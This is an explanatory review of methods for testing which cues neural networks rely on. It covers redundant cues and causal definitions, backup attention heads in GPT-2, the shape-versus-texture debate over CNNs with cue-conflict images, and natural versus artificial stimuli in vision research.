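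Suppose a caption says "cat" and adds 2.5 to the log-odds of "cat", the image shows a dog and subtracts 1.5, and the model has no prior preference. The log-odds total +1, so the probability of "cat" is 73%. If blurring the image reduces its contribution to −0.5, the probability rises to 88%. If a sharper image contributes −3.5, it falls to 27%. The model would seem to prefer text in the first two tests and images in the third, although it follows the same rule in all three. The paper finds that models' preferences shift with the reliability of either source. The formula also predicts that each source shifts the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone, which researchers can check.

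### When the shape of the curve misleads

Stronger edits usually disturb the input more, so a rising curve doesn't prove that a model responds to the cue. Even Yang and colleagues' paraphrases flipped more answers when they changed more of the text. A researcher can control for this by matching a placebo to the test edit at every strength and measuring the gap between the two curves.

A jump also does not prove that the model is responding to editing. In the classifier without artefacts, the score falls steadily as the texture changes, but the label switches from "cat" to "elephant" at t = −2/3. A researcher who recorded only labels would see a sudden change. Averaging over many images can hide abrupt switches, because images that switch at different strengths together produce a smooth curve. The model's scores or probabilities for individual images show whether its response is gradual or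 sudden.

The curve's shape also depends on how the researcher measures strength. Depth from motion and depth from texture are both measured in centimetres, but shape and texture have no common unit, and a blend with a texture weight of 0.5 doesn't necessarily contain half the evidence. Changing the scale can change the size of the slope and whether the curve is straight, but not whether the output keeps rising, as long as the scale puts the strengths in the right order.

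In text, changing only three of a patient's six pronouns from "he" to "she" produces something stranger than either the original or the full edit, so a model's response could be most distorted in the middle of the curve. It may be better to vary how strongly a coherent text suggests the patient's gender, for example by using first names that belong to women 60%, 80% or 99% of the time. If one clear pronoun is enough for the model to infer the patient's gender, though, its real response to gender will jump at the first "she" and then stay flat, exactly as a response to the editing itself would.

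## Can redundant cues hide a feature that a model uses?

If one pronoun is enough for a model to infer a patient's gender, deleting a single "she" from notes that contain six of them will not change the model's output, however much the model relies on gender. The model's conclusion is *overdetermined*, meaning that two or more cues are each enough to produce it. A test that removes one cue at a time can then miss every cue the model uses.

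The table compares three hypothetical image classifiers. The first answers "bird" if it detects feathers or a beak, the second checks only for a beak, and the third checks only for sky in the background, which is present in all four images.

| Feathers | Beak | Feathers or beak | Beak only | Sky only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | bird | bird | bird |
| Removed | Present | bird | bird | bird |
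| Present | Removed | bird | not bird | bird |
| Removed | Removed | not bird | not bird | bird |

If "bird" counts as 1 and "not bird" as 0, removing only the feathers has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0 on all three classifiers, so this test can't distinguish a classifier that uses feathers from one that ignores them. Removing only the beak identifies the beak-only classifier, but distinguishing the other two requires removing both cues.

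Shapley values do give feathers credit. Adding feathers first to an image with neither cue raises the output from 0 to 1, and the beak then adds nothing. In the other order, the beak adds 1 and the feathers add nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each cue (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. In the beak-only classifier, the beak gets 1 and feathers get 0. Calculating these values requires testing the image with neither cue, which a researcher who removes one cue at a time never does. Cue suppression has the same problem, since a model may lose little accuracy without texture because shape is enough, or without shape because texture is enough.

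Recording scores instead of labels sometimes solves the problem. Suppose the log-odds of "bird" are −1 plus 3 for each cue, so they are 5 with both cues, 2 with one and −1 with neither. Removing either cue leaves the label unchanged but lowers the log-odds by 3. If the classifier instead counts only the strongest cue, the log-odds are 2 with one cue or both, and removing one doesn't change even the score. Mueller (2024) suggests in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that causes inside neural networks often add up, which makes each one detectable. Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model at the time. But researchers often discard effects below some threshold, which can hide a cue that has only a small effect while the others are present.

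### The but-for test

Removing one cue at a time applies lawyers' but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example where this test fails. An arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so the test implies that neither caused it.

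*Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, defines actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. The definition allows the test to hold other variables at chosen values. If the arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would depend on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. Similarly, if the beak is absent, the classifier's answer depends on the feathers. To avoid counting too many things as causes, the definition also requires, roughly, that a candidate cause still produce the outcome under the chosen values, even when other variables on its path return to their actual values.

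In the modified version, Halpern holds other variables only at their actual values. The bird in the photograph has a beak, and as long as the beak stays, removing the feathers doesn't change the answer. The cause is then the combination of feathers and beak, and each is only *part* of a cause. The combination must also be minimal. Removing the feathers, beak and sky also changes the answer, but the sky isn't part of the cause because removing the feathers and beak is enough.

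These definitions call for different experiments. Under the original definition, a researcher would remove the beak and then see whether the feathers matter. Under the modified one, they would remove both cues together and check that no smaller removal changes the answer. The group of cues that must be removed together can be large. Halpern discusses an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2, where eight of A's supporters would have had to switch to B to change the result. A sentiment classifier that adds up many words of praise can similarly give the same answer when any one of them is removed.

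Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that whether something counts as a cause also depends on how we describe the situation. If a researcher treated feathers and beak as a single cue, "bird parts", that cue would pass the ordinary but-for test.

### Backup cues

In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but without her throw, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Philosophers call this *preemption*. It differs from the forest fire because only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break.

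A classifier can have a backup cue in the same sense. Suppose it looks for a beak and checks for feathers only if it finds none. It doesn't use the feathers in an ordinary photograph of a bird, yet it gives the same answers as a classifier that always checks both, for all four combinations of beak and feathers being present or absent. No edits to these cues can therefore distinguish the two classifiers by their labels. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes regarding a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence for it. By that standard, the four answers alone don't justify calling feathers a backup.

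The evidence can come from the steps between cause and effect. Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw fails this test. To apply the test to the classifier, a researcher would remove the beak while preventing the feather check from starting, which requires access to the model's internal computation.

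In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads, components that move information between words, as the main source of this answer and eight others as backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. The preference also fell sharply when Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the heads they had identified as backups at their original values.

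To find backups, they measured how much the effect of removing each head grew once the main heads were gone. This ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they replaced the first step with removing other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The figure fell to 40%, so damage alone doesn't explain the result. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement that examines components one at a time in the intact model.

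*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that such models repair themselves, and attributes the effect to counterweights that already oppose the answer in the intact model. For example, a main component might add 3 to the score while a counterweight responds to it by subtracting 2. Removing the main component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 1, as if a backup had restored the other 2. Freezing the counterweight at −2 would make the score fall by the full 3, so Gong and colleagues' test with frozen heads can't rule out this explanation. Their joint-removal test is better evidence for real backups, because the counterweight in this example contributes nothing once the main component is gone, and removing it too wouldn't lower the score further.

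### Testing combinations of cues

The most complete remedy is a factorial design, which tests every combination of present and absent cues. With two cues, the four outputs give an interaction:

f(both) − f(feathers only) − f(beak only) + f(neither) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

The interaction would be 0 if the cues' effects were additive, and +1 if the classifier needed both cues. A negative value means each cue matters less when the other is present.

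Equivalently, removing two redundant cues together does more damage than the sum of the separate removals. This makes one recent result harder to interpret. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a model trained on single-cell data, removing internal features one at a time, in pairs and in threes to cover all seven combinations for each of eight triplets. In earlier tests on 20 pairs, removing both features always had less effect than the sum of the separate removals, which the researchers call redundancy. The features may have overlapping effects, but a classifier that needs both feathers and a beak would show the same pattern, because removing either cue, or both, has an effect of 1.

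The number of conditions doubles with each cue, so ten cues require 1,024 versions of every image and twenty require more than a million. A smaller design removes each cue from the full image and tests each cue alone. Ten cues then need only 22 versions: the full image, ten with one cue missing, ten with one cue alone and one with none. Removing a cue shows whether the classifier needs it, and testing it alone shows whether it is sufficient. Mueller similarly recommends both removing causes and inserting them where they are absent.

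This smaller set of tests can still miss the effect of every cue. Suppose a classifier answers "bird" if it finds at least two of feathers, a beak and wings. Removing one cue leaves two, so the answer stays "bird". Adding one cue to an image with none leaves the answer at "not bird", because one cue is not enough. Every measured effect is 0, although each cue has a Shapley value of 1/3. Only a comparison between images missing one cue and images missing two shows that the classifier uses these cues.

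A researcher who already suspects which cues are redundant needs just one more edited image, with all of those cues removed. If the answer changes, at least one of the cues matters, but the test doesn't show which. If the answer doesn't change, the cues may still matter, because the model may have another way to reach the same answer. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), researchers removed fifteen internal features that help GPT-2 choose the right name, and the model still answered correctly on 98% of prompts.

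Removing cues together also moves the input further from the training data. Photographs often show birds with their beaks hidden, but rarely with neither beak nor feathers visible. Suppose the sky-only classifier answers "not bird" whenever two large patches of an image are blank. It would then answer "bird" with either cue removed and "not bird" with both removed, just like the classifier that uses feathers or a beak. A suitable placebo would blank out two equally large areas that contain neither cue nor sky. Testing one cue alone can move the input even further from the training data, since with ten cues it means removing the other nine. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn of the same trade-off inside language models, where removing one feature may have no effect because of redundancy, but editing several at once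 can create internal states that never occur naturally.

### Models trained on redundant cues

A model may learn only one of several cues that are redundant in its training data, as Scimeca and colleagues showed with networks that followed colour. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on data where two features each predicted the label perfectly. They tried to recover each feature from the network's internal values with a linear classifier. When colour and shape were redundant, they could recover colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, in some layers less well than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was easier to recover. The favoured feature was the one easier to recover from the untrained network. However, a network may represent a feature without using it to choose an answer.

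In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) directly tested which features networks use. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, the researchers shuffled one half among the images so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to 50%, the chance level, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference, which showed that the networks had learned only the digit. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex ones were more reliable.

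Because the score can shift without changing the label, Shah and colleagues also checked that the distribution of scores stayed essentially the same. But shuffling can't detect whether the network uses the vehicle half as a backup only when there is no digit, because every shuffled image still contains one. Testing the vehicle half alone would check for this, though training on images that always contain a digit does little to encourage such a backup.

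Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used the same images to make networks learn the neglected cue. He trained a small network, identified the strongest directions in its weights, and trained a new network that could not use those directions. He repeated this, blocking more directions each time. Swapping the digits for those of the other class gave the first network an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the vehicles had no effect. Later networks had error rates above 60% when the vehicles were swapped, but they also made more mistakes on unedited images.

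Yunis also tried to recover the vehicle from the networks' middle layers, and succeeded 65% of the time for early networks and 69% for later ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between early and later networks is about as large as the variation among the later results. But the 65% suggests that some information about the vehicle was present even in networks whose answers didn't depend on it. Yunis cautions that both figures may be high because the classifier he used to recover the vehicle was powerful. His method for changing what networks learn did not work on larger image classifiers.

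*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the preference for simple cues as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The totals for n examples are 100 + 0.5n and 1,000 + 0.1n bits, so the complex rule has the shorter total beyond 2,250 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. If both cues predict the label perfectly, as the digit and vehicle do, neither rule needs corrections, so the complex rule's total stays longer and more data of the same kind would not favour it.

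Making the simple cue harder to see may not help either. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models often still learned a degraded cue if it predicted the label. They relied less on a cue that stayed visible but predicted the label less reliably early in training. But on natural images with added textures, further training on data where the texture predicted the label quickly reversed this benefit. Researchers therefore need to repeat tests for redundant cues when a model is trained further.

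## What have cue-conflict images shown about shape and texture?

With a cue-conflict image, unlike one with redundant cues, the model's output shows which cue it follows. The best-known claim based on such images, from Geirhos and colleagues, is that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as ResNet-50 recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people recognise them by shape. CNNs build up an answer from small, overlapping regions of an image.

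### The original experiment

Style transfer gradually adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it resembles a photograph of an object in shape and a second picture in texture. A pretrained network measures both resemblances. At each location, the new picture must produce roughly the same values inside the network as the photograph, which keeps the object's outline and parts in place. Over the picture as a whole, features must also occur together about as often as they do in the texture picture, which reproduces the surface pattern without its original arrangement.

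Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 texture pictures, three from each category. For animals, the texture pictures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. A single bottle has no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the main test classified every source picture correctly.

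The two sets allow 160 × 48 = 7,680 combinations. The researchers made 1,280 of them, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of a shape category and a texture category. They left out of the analysis the 80 images in which both categories were the same, which left 1,200 images with a conflict.

Ten people classified the images. In each trial, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 and a noise pattern for 200. The noise limited how long the brain could process the image, which made the comparison with networks fairer. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons, and the researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the researchers converted to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

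They summarised the answers as *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For an image of a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among answers of these two kinds, so any other answer, such as "truck", is excluded. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

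Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network's shape bias was 81%, so the same architecture can learn to follow shape. They suggest that texture is enough to classify ordinary photographs, so networks trained on them don't learn to follow shape.

Two of their control experiments matter for the later dispute. In one, they filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, though Geirhos and colleagues found the images harder to interpret because they separated shape and texture less clearly. In the other, they told ten new participants to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, but the participants still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers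 concluded that people find it very hard to ignore shape, but the textures may also have been hard to recognise.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object that the repainted images bias networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer puts the texture in the background as well as on the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture category. It also transfers colours and pieces of contour, so the edit is fat-handed. People answered by clicking on simple outline icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

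To test cue suppression instead, they used 800 photographs from 16 categories and four edits:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces and largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

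Twenty people took part, with the same timing as in the original study. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the edited images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
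| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this dependence. The conclusion about local shape depends on using the 6 × 6 grid, because with the 3 × 3 shuffle, the standard ResNet-50 lost slightly less accuracy than it did from weaker texture. The figures also depend on the scoring rule, which counted a network's answer only if its probability was above 50%. When the researchers took the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 scored 36% rather than 28% for local shape and 84% rather than 80% for texture.

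A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 photographs with high confidence. Such photographs probably contain several clear cues, so weakening one may reduce accuracy only slightly. In a harder test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell to an average of 62% of its original level with weaker texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more for 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, guacamole and stone walls, which look much the same after shuffling.

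The results also depend on what a network learns to classify. Weakening texture reduced accuracy much more in ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images than in those trained on everyday photographs. Many of the aerial categories, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by repeated patterns. On medical images, removing colour often reduced accuracy the most.

### Were the edits equally strong?

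A network can lose more accuracy from one edit than from another because it depends more on the cue being edited, or because the edit removes more information. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained after editing. Their texture score combines local contrast with the amount of fine detail, and their shape score measures how well edges and brightness gradients line up with those in the original image. A filter almost identical to the one in the main experiment left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18.

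These scores don't share a common scale, so we can't conclude from them that shape lost more information than texture, or that the two edits were equally strong. The shape score falls whenever edges move, even if they are still easy to recognise. A filter that removed more of the texture would probably have lowered accuracy further.

Shuffling also creates straight borders between pieces that don't belong together. To measure the effect of these borders, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide strips along them from a shuffled image and pasted them onto the unshuffled original. The table shows the percentage of accuracy that remained with an 8 × 8 grid.

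| | Borders only | Full shuffle | Share of the loss that borders alone produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54.0 | 6.9 | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4 | 34.4 | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1 | 34.7 | 14% |

Burgert and colleagues are right that borders don't explain the whole loss. But for the standard ResNet-50, the borders alone caused a loss of 46 percentage points, compared with 93 for shuffling. Some of those 46 points may be an effect of shape, because the pasted strips interrupt the object's contours.

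Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the edits on a common scale. They described each image by the amount of detail at different scales and positions, then found the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories in unedited photographs. Their measure of separability, J, is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage that an edit does is

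SDI = 1 − J(edited images) / J(unedited images)

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the *semantic degradation index* (SDI) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and bent them like a rubber sheet to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. The researchers conclude that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape.

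The switch to different edits may explain this reversal better than the matching does. Even before matching, with each edit at one representative strength, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. The ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after bending. Bending keeps neighbouring parts of an object together and adds no borders, so it may harm a network that uses local contours less than shuffling does. Blurring weakens edges as well as texture.

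Two edits with the same SDI may not remove equal amounts of what a network needs, because the network may use quite different information from the measurements behind SDI. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the SDI scale to the same 800 images they then edited, using up to 512 dimensions, so some of the separability that the edits removed may have been peculiar to those images.

### What shape bias leaves out

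In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question how researchers made and scored the repainted images. One concern is leakage between the shape and texture cues. They compared which shape categories networks recognised best in the repainted images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. The results for the repainted images agreed mainly with those for edge drawings, which suggests that the "shape" in the repainted images consists largely of local contours. Accuracy on the texture categories was also related to accuracy on pure shapes, as would be expected if a texture image for "bottle" contains bottles and therefore their shapes.

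The cues also vary in strength from image to image. For example, a keyboard given an elephant's skin is no longer recognisable as a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both categories in each image. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. People in the original study may therefore have shown a high shape bias partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

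A single average also hides differences between pairs of cues. In *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) tested two macaques on images from the original study. When the cues did not conflict, the macaques recognised shapes with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the shape. Accuracy fell to 0.14 for elephant shapes with a chair texture, but the size of the effect varied between pairs. Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques use shape less consistently than people do, and that their use of it depends on context.

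The shape-bias formula creates a further problem because it discards every answer that names neither cue. Suppose that one network names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another names them in 80% and 20%:

8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8

80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

The two networks have the same shape bias, although the first recognises neither cue in 90% of the images and the second always recognises one. Shape bias can also rise when a network gets no better at recognising shapes. If a network names the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 60%, its shape bias is 25%. If it later names the texture in only 20% of images and still names the shape in 20%, its shape bias doubles to 50%.

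Restricting the possible answers can conceal such failures. Suppose an image has a cat's shape, and a network's most probable class for it is "rabbit", followed by "cat". Rabbits are not among the 16 categories, so a researcher who considers only those categories would record "cat", which counts as a shape answer.

When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers that ImageNet-trained CNNs could give, the networks on average named the shape in 20% of the repainted images and the texture in 30%. With the full set of labels, they named the shape in only 4% and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers named neither.

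Restricting a network's answers can change its shape bias much less than its accuracies. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% with restricted answers and a little under 20% with all labels, so its preference for texture does not depend on the restriction. Restricting the answers also makes sense when comparing networks with people, because the people had only 16 options. But a researcher should then report how often a network's unrestricted answer names either cue.

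To replace the repainted images, Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new ones, each with a single cue. For shape, they drew an object's contours as white lines on black. For texture, they cut patches from the inside of an object and rearranged them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. Over the full set of labels, the CNNs classified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures correctly.

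These figures are much higher than 4% and 21%, but the new images contain no competing cue. The researchers also chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten others with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The comparison shows that networks can recognise both cues under favourable conditions, but not how much of the improvement comes from clearer cues, easier categories or the absence of conflict.

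Kim and colleagues also replaced the ratio with separate *sensitivity* scores for shape and texture. Each score is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's rank in the network's list of answers, so a correct label in first place scores 1 and one in second place scores 0.5. The table compares three versions of ResNet-50. Adversarial training means training a network on images with small changes chosen to fool it.

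| Training | Shape bias (repainted images, restricted answers) | Shape sensitivity (new images) | Texture sensitivity (new images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Training on repainted photographs increased both shape bias and the ability to recognise shapes. Adversarial training more than tripled shape bias but made the network worse at recognising either shape or texture on its own. Comparing only shape bias would therefore make adversarial training seem by far the better way to teach a network about shape.

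Kim and colleagues also treat the high shape bias after adversarial training as an error in the old test, because they expect this training to favour neither cue. That expectation could be wrong, since adversarial training may really change which cue a model follows when the two conflict, even if it makes line drawings harder to recognise. Tests with the new images showed the expected effects of other training methods only when the categories were distinctive. With ambiguous categories, none of the four methods that should encourage the use of shape had a statistically significant effect on the preference for shape or texture.

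### Simple shapes with simple textures

In photographs, texture and local shape are often hard to separate. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) avoids this difficulty with much simpler images. In the training data, every square is filled with stripes and every circle with dots, so either shape or texture is enough to identify the class. The objects vary in size and position independently of class. The texture covers only the object, which removes the problem of textured backgrounds.

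Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 images and averaged the results over ten runs. The networks were tested under four conditions: both cues together, the textures swapped, texture alone and shape alone. For texture alone, the pattern filled the whole image, because any visible edge would reveal a shape. The networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed, and when the textures were swapped, they classified the images by texture. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so the single-cue results were consistent with the conflict result.

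This is good evidence that a standard network can favour texture even when the data give it no reason to and style transfer plays no part. In *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam argues that networks which seem to use shape typically respond to local fragments, without representing how the parts of an object fit together. This would fit Burgert and colleagues' finding that the 6 × 6 shuffle hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than the 3 × 3 one did. Both results are compatible with a network that makes little use of an object's overall outline.

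Kayyam has weaker evidence for the broader claim that convolution itself causes the preference for texture and that more data will therefore not remove it. A network without convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so stripes and dots may simply have been easier to learn than squares and circles of varying size. A version of the CNN that keeps only its strongest internal responses used shape more, but not on textured digits and clothing. Training on repainted photographs also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% without changing its architecture. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, and that the preference for texture can return on different data. Tests with repainted images can't settle this alone, because they measure only behaviour.

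### Preference, dependence and ability

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. The repainted images show which cue a network prefers when shape and texture conflict. Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. measure how much a network's accuracy on natural photographs depends on each cue. Single-cue images test whether a network can use a cue at all.

Each question can have a different answer for the cat and elephant classifier, which gives shape a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 1.5. Suppose that editing leaves no traces and that in 20% of natural photographs the animal is too far away to see its texture. The classifier guesses when the score is 0.

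| Test | Score for a cat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's shape with elephant's skin | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | It answers "elephant", so it prefers texture |
| Texture removed from all photographs | 1 | Accuracy stays at 100% |
| Shape removed from all photographs | 1.5 in 80% of photographs, 0 in the rest | Accuracy falls to 90%, so it depends more on shape |
| One clear cue alone | 1 for shape, 1.5 for texture | It answers "cat" both times, so it can use either cue |

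This classifier follows texture in every clear conflict, yet shape is the only cue whose removal reduces its accuracy. Both "texture-biased" and "shape-reliant" are therefore accurate descriptions of it. So a preference for texture in repainted images can't rule out that a network depends on shape in natural photographs, or the reverse.

The evidence on preference is the most consistent. ResNet-50 follows texture in the repainted images with either set of answers, and Kayyam's small networks do the same without style transfer. The preference is weaker with filled silhouettes, so its strength depends on the images.

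Studies disagree about which cue models depend on more. In their comparison of everyday, aerial and medical images, Burgert and colleagues found much the same pattern when they rotated the pieces instead of shuffling them and used a blur to weaken texture. Jiang and colleagues also used a blur, but they disrupted shape by bending the image and found that texture mattered more. The order of the two cues may therefore depend on how researchers disrupt shape. Still, shuffling small pieces of a photograph lowers accuracy sharply, and blurring the photograph also lowers it. Ranking the two cues would require edits of equal strength, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure an edit's strength.

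## Should tests use natural or artificial stimuli?

Outside the laboratory, a network rarely receives an image of a cat with elephant skin or a photograph cut into shuffled squares. Researchers who study human and animal vision use stimuli that are just as unnatural, and they have long disagreed about how much they can learn from them about ordinary vision. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published arguments for both sides in the same issue.

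### The case for artificial stimuli

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) draws on the history of research into the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Physiologists mostly studied its neurons with simple patterns such as bars and gratings (parallel stripes), whose position, orientation and contrast they could vary one at a time. They first modelled a neuron as a filter that responds when the image resembles a certain pattern. Later experiments revealed mechanisms missing from this model. For example, neurons adjust their sensitivity to the contrast of the image, and a stimulus just outside the area a neuron responds to can weaken its response. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers discovered all of these mechanisms with artificial stimuli.

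Their main objection to natural images is that scientists don't understand the images' complex statistics well enough to design a controlled experiment with them. One difficulty is that the features of natural images are correlated. A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to show it many images and average the ones that made it fire. Suppose a neuron responds only to the brightness of pixel A. If all the pixels vary independently, the average will be unusually bright only at A. In natural images, however, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If A and its neighbour B have a correlation of 0.9 and vary equally, the average will also be brighter than usual at B, by about 90% as much as at A, although the neuron ignores B. Researchers can correct for this if the neuron works in a simple way. Otherwise they have to make assumptions about the very computation they are trying to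 discover.

Rust and Movshon would still use natural images to explore little-understood areas of the brain and to test finished models. But if a model failed such a test, they would return to designed stimuli to find out what the model is missing.

### The case for natural stimuli

Felsen and Dan (2005) argue in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital, because most ideas about sensory processing come from simple stimuli that may not be enough to explain how animals perform real tasks. In *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) found that some neurons are more sensitive to their preferred features in natural scenes than in random patterns. The cause was how the scenes' components line up, for example to form edges, rather than how much contrast the scenes contain at each scale. A single grating has only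 one component, so it could not have revealed this effect. But every natural image contains both alignment and contrast, so natural images alone could not have shown which one was responsible.

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik had argued more generally that researchers should sample situations just as they sample people to draw conclusions about a population. He called this approach *representative design*. In his study of how people judge size, an experimenter followed a student through daily life and asked at various moments for the size of whatever the student was looking at. A laboratory experiment that varies size, distance and lighting independently can create combinations that people never meet. In Brunswik's view, its results may therefore be a poor guide to how well people judge size in their own surroundings. However, cues that occur together in the world also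 occur together in a representative sample, which makes it hard to tell which of them people use.

Artificial stimuli also leave out much of the variation in natural scenes. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* points out that natural images of things moving at the same speed, or lying at the same depth, vary far more than the drifting stripes and random dots used in most experiments. A model that estimates speed correctly from drifting stripes may therefore fail on natural images.

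### Testing models on the other kind of stimulus

The two sides agree on a standard of success. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), including both Rust and Dan, write in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that the test of our understanding is whether we can predict how neurons will respond to any stimulus, artificial or natural.

By this standard, models based on simple stimuli can do badly. In *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) recorded from the primary visual cortex of macaques and fitted one set of models to responses to gratings and another to responses to a stimulus with natural statistics. The second set predicted responses to new natural stimuli more than twice as accurately on average. Rust and Movshon argue that a poor prediction of this kind need not mean that gratings are inadequate, because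 the fitted models usually lack mechanisms that experiments with gratings have already revealed.

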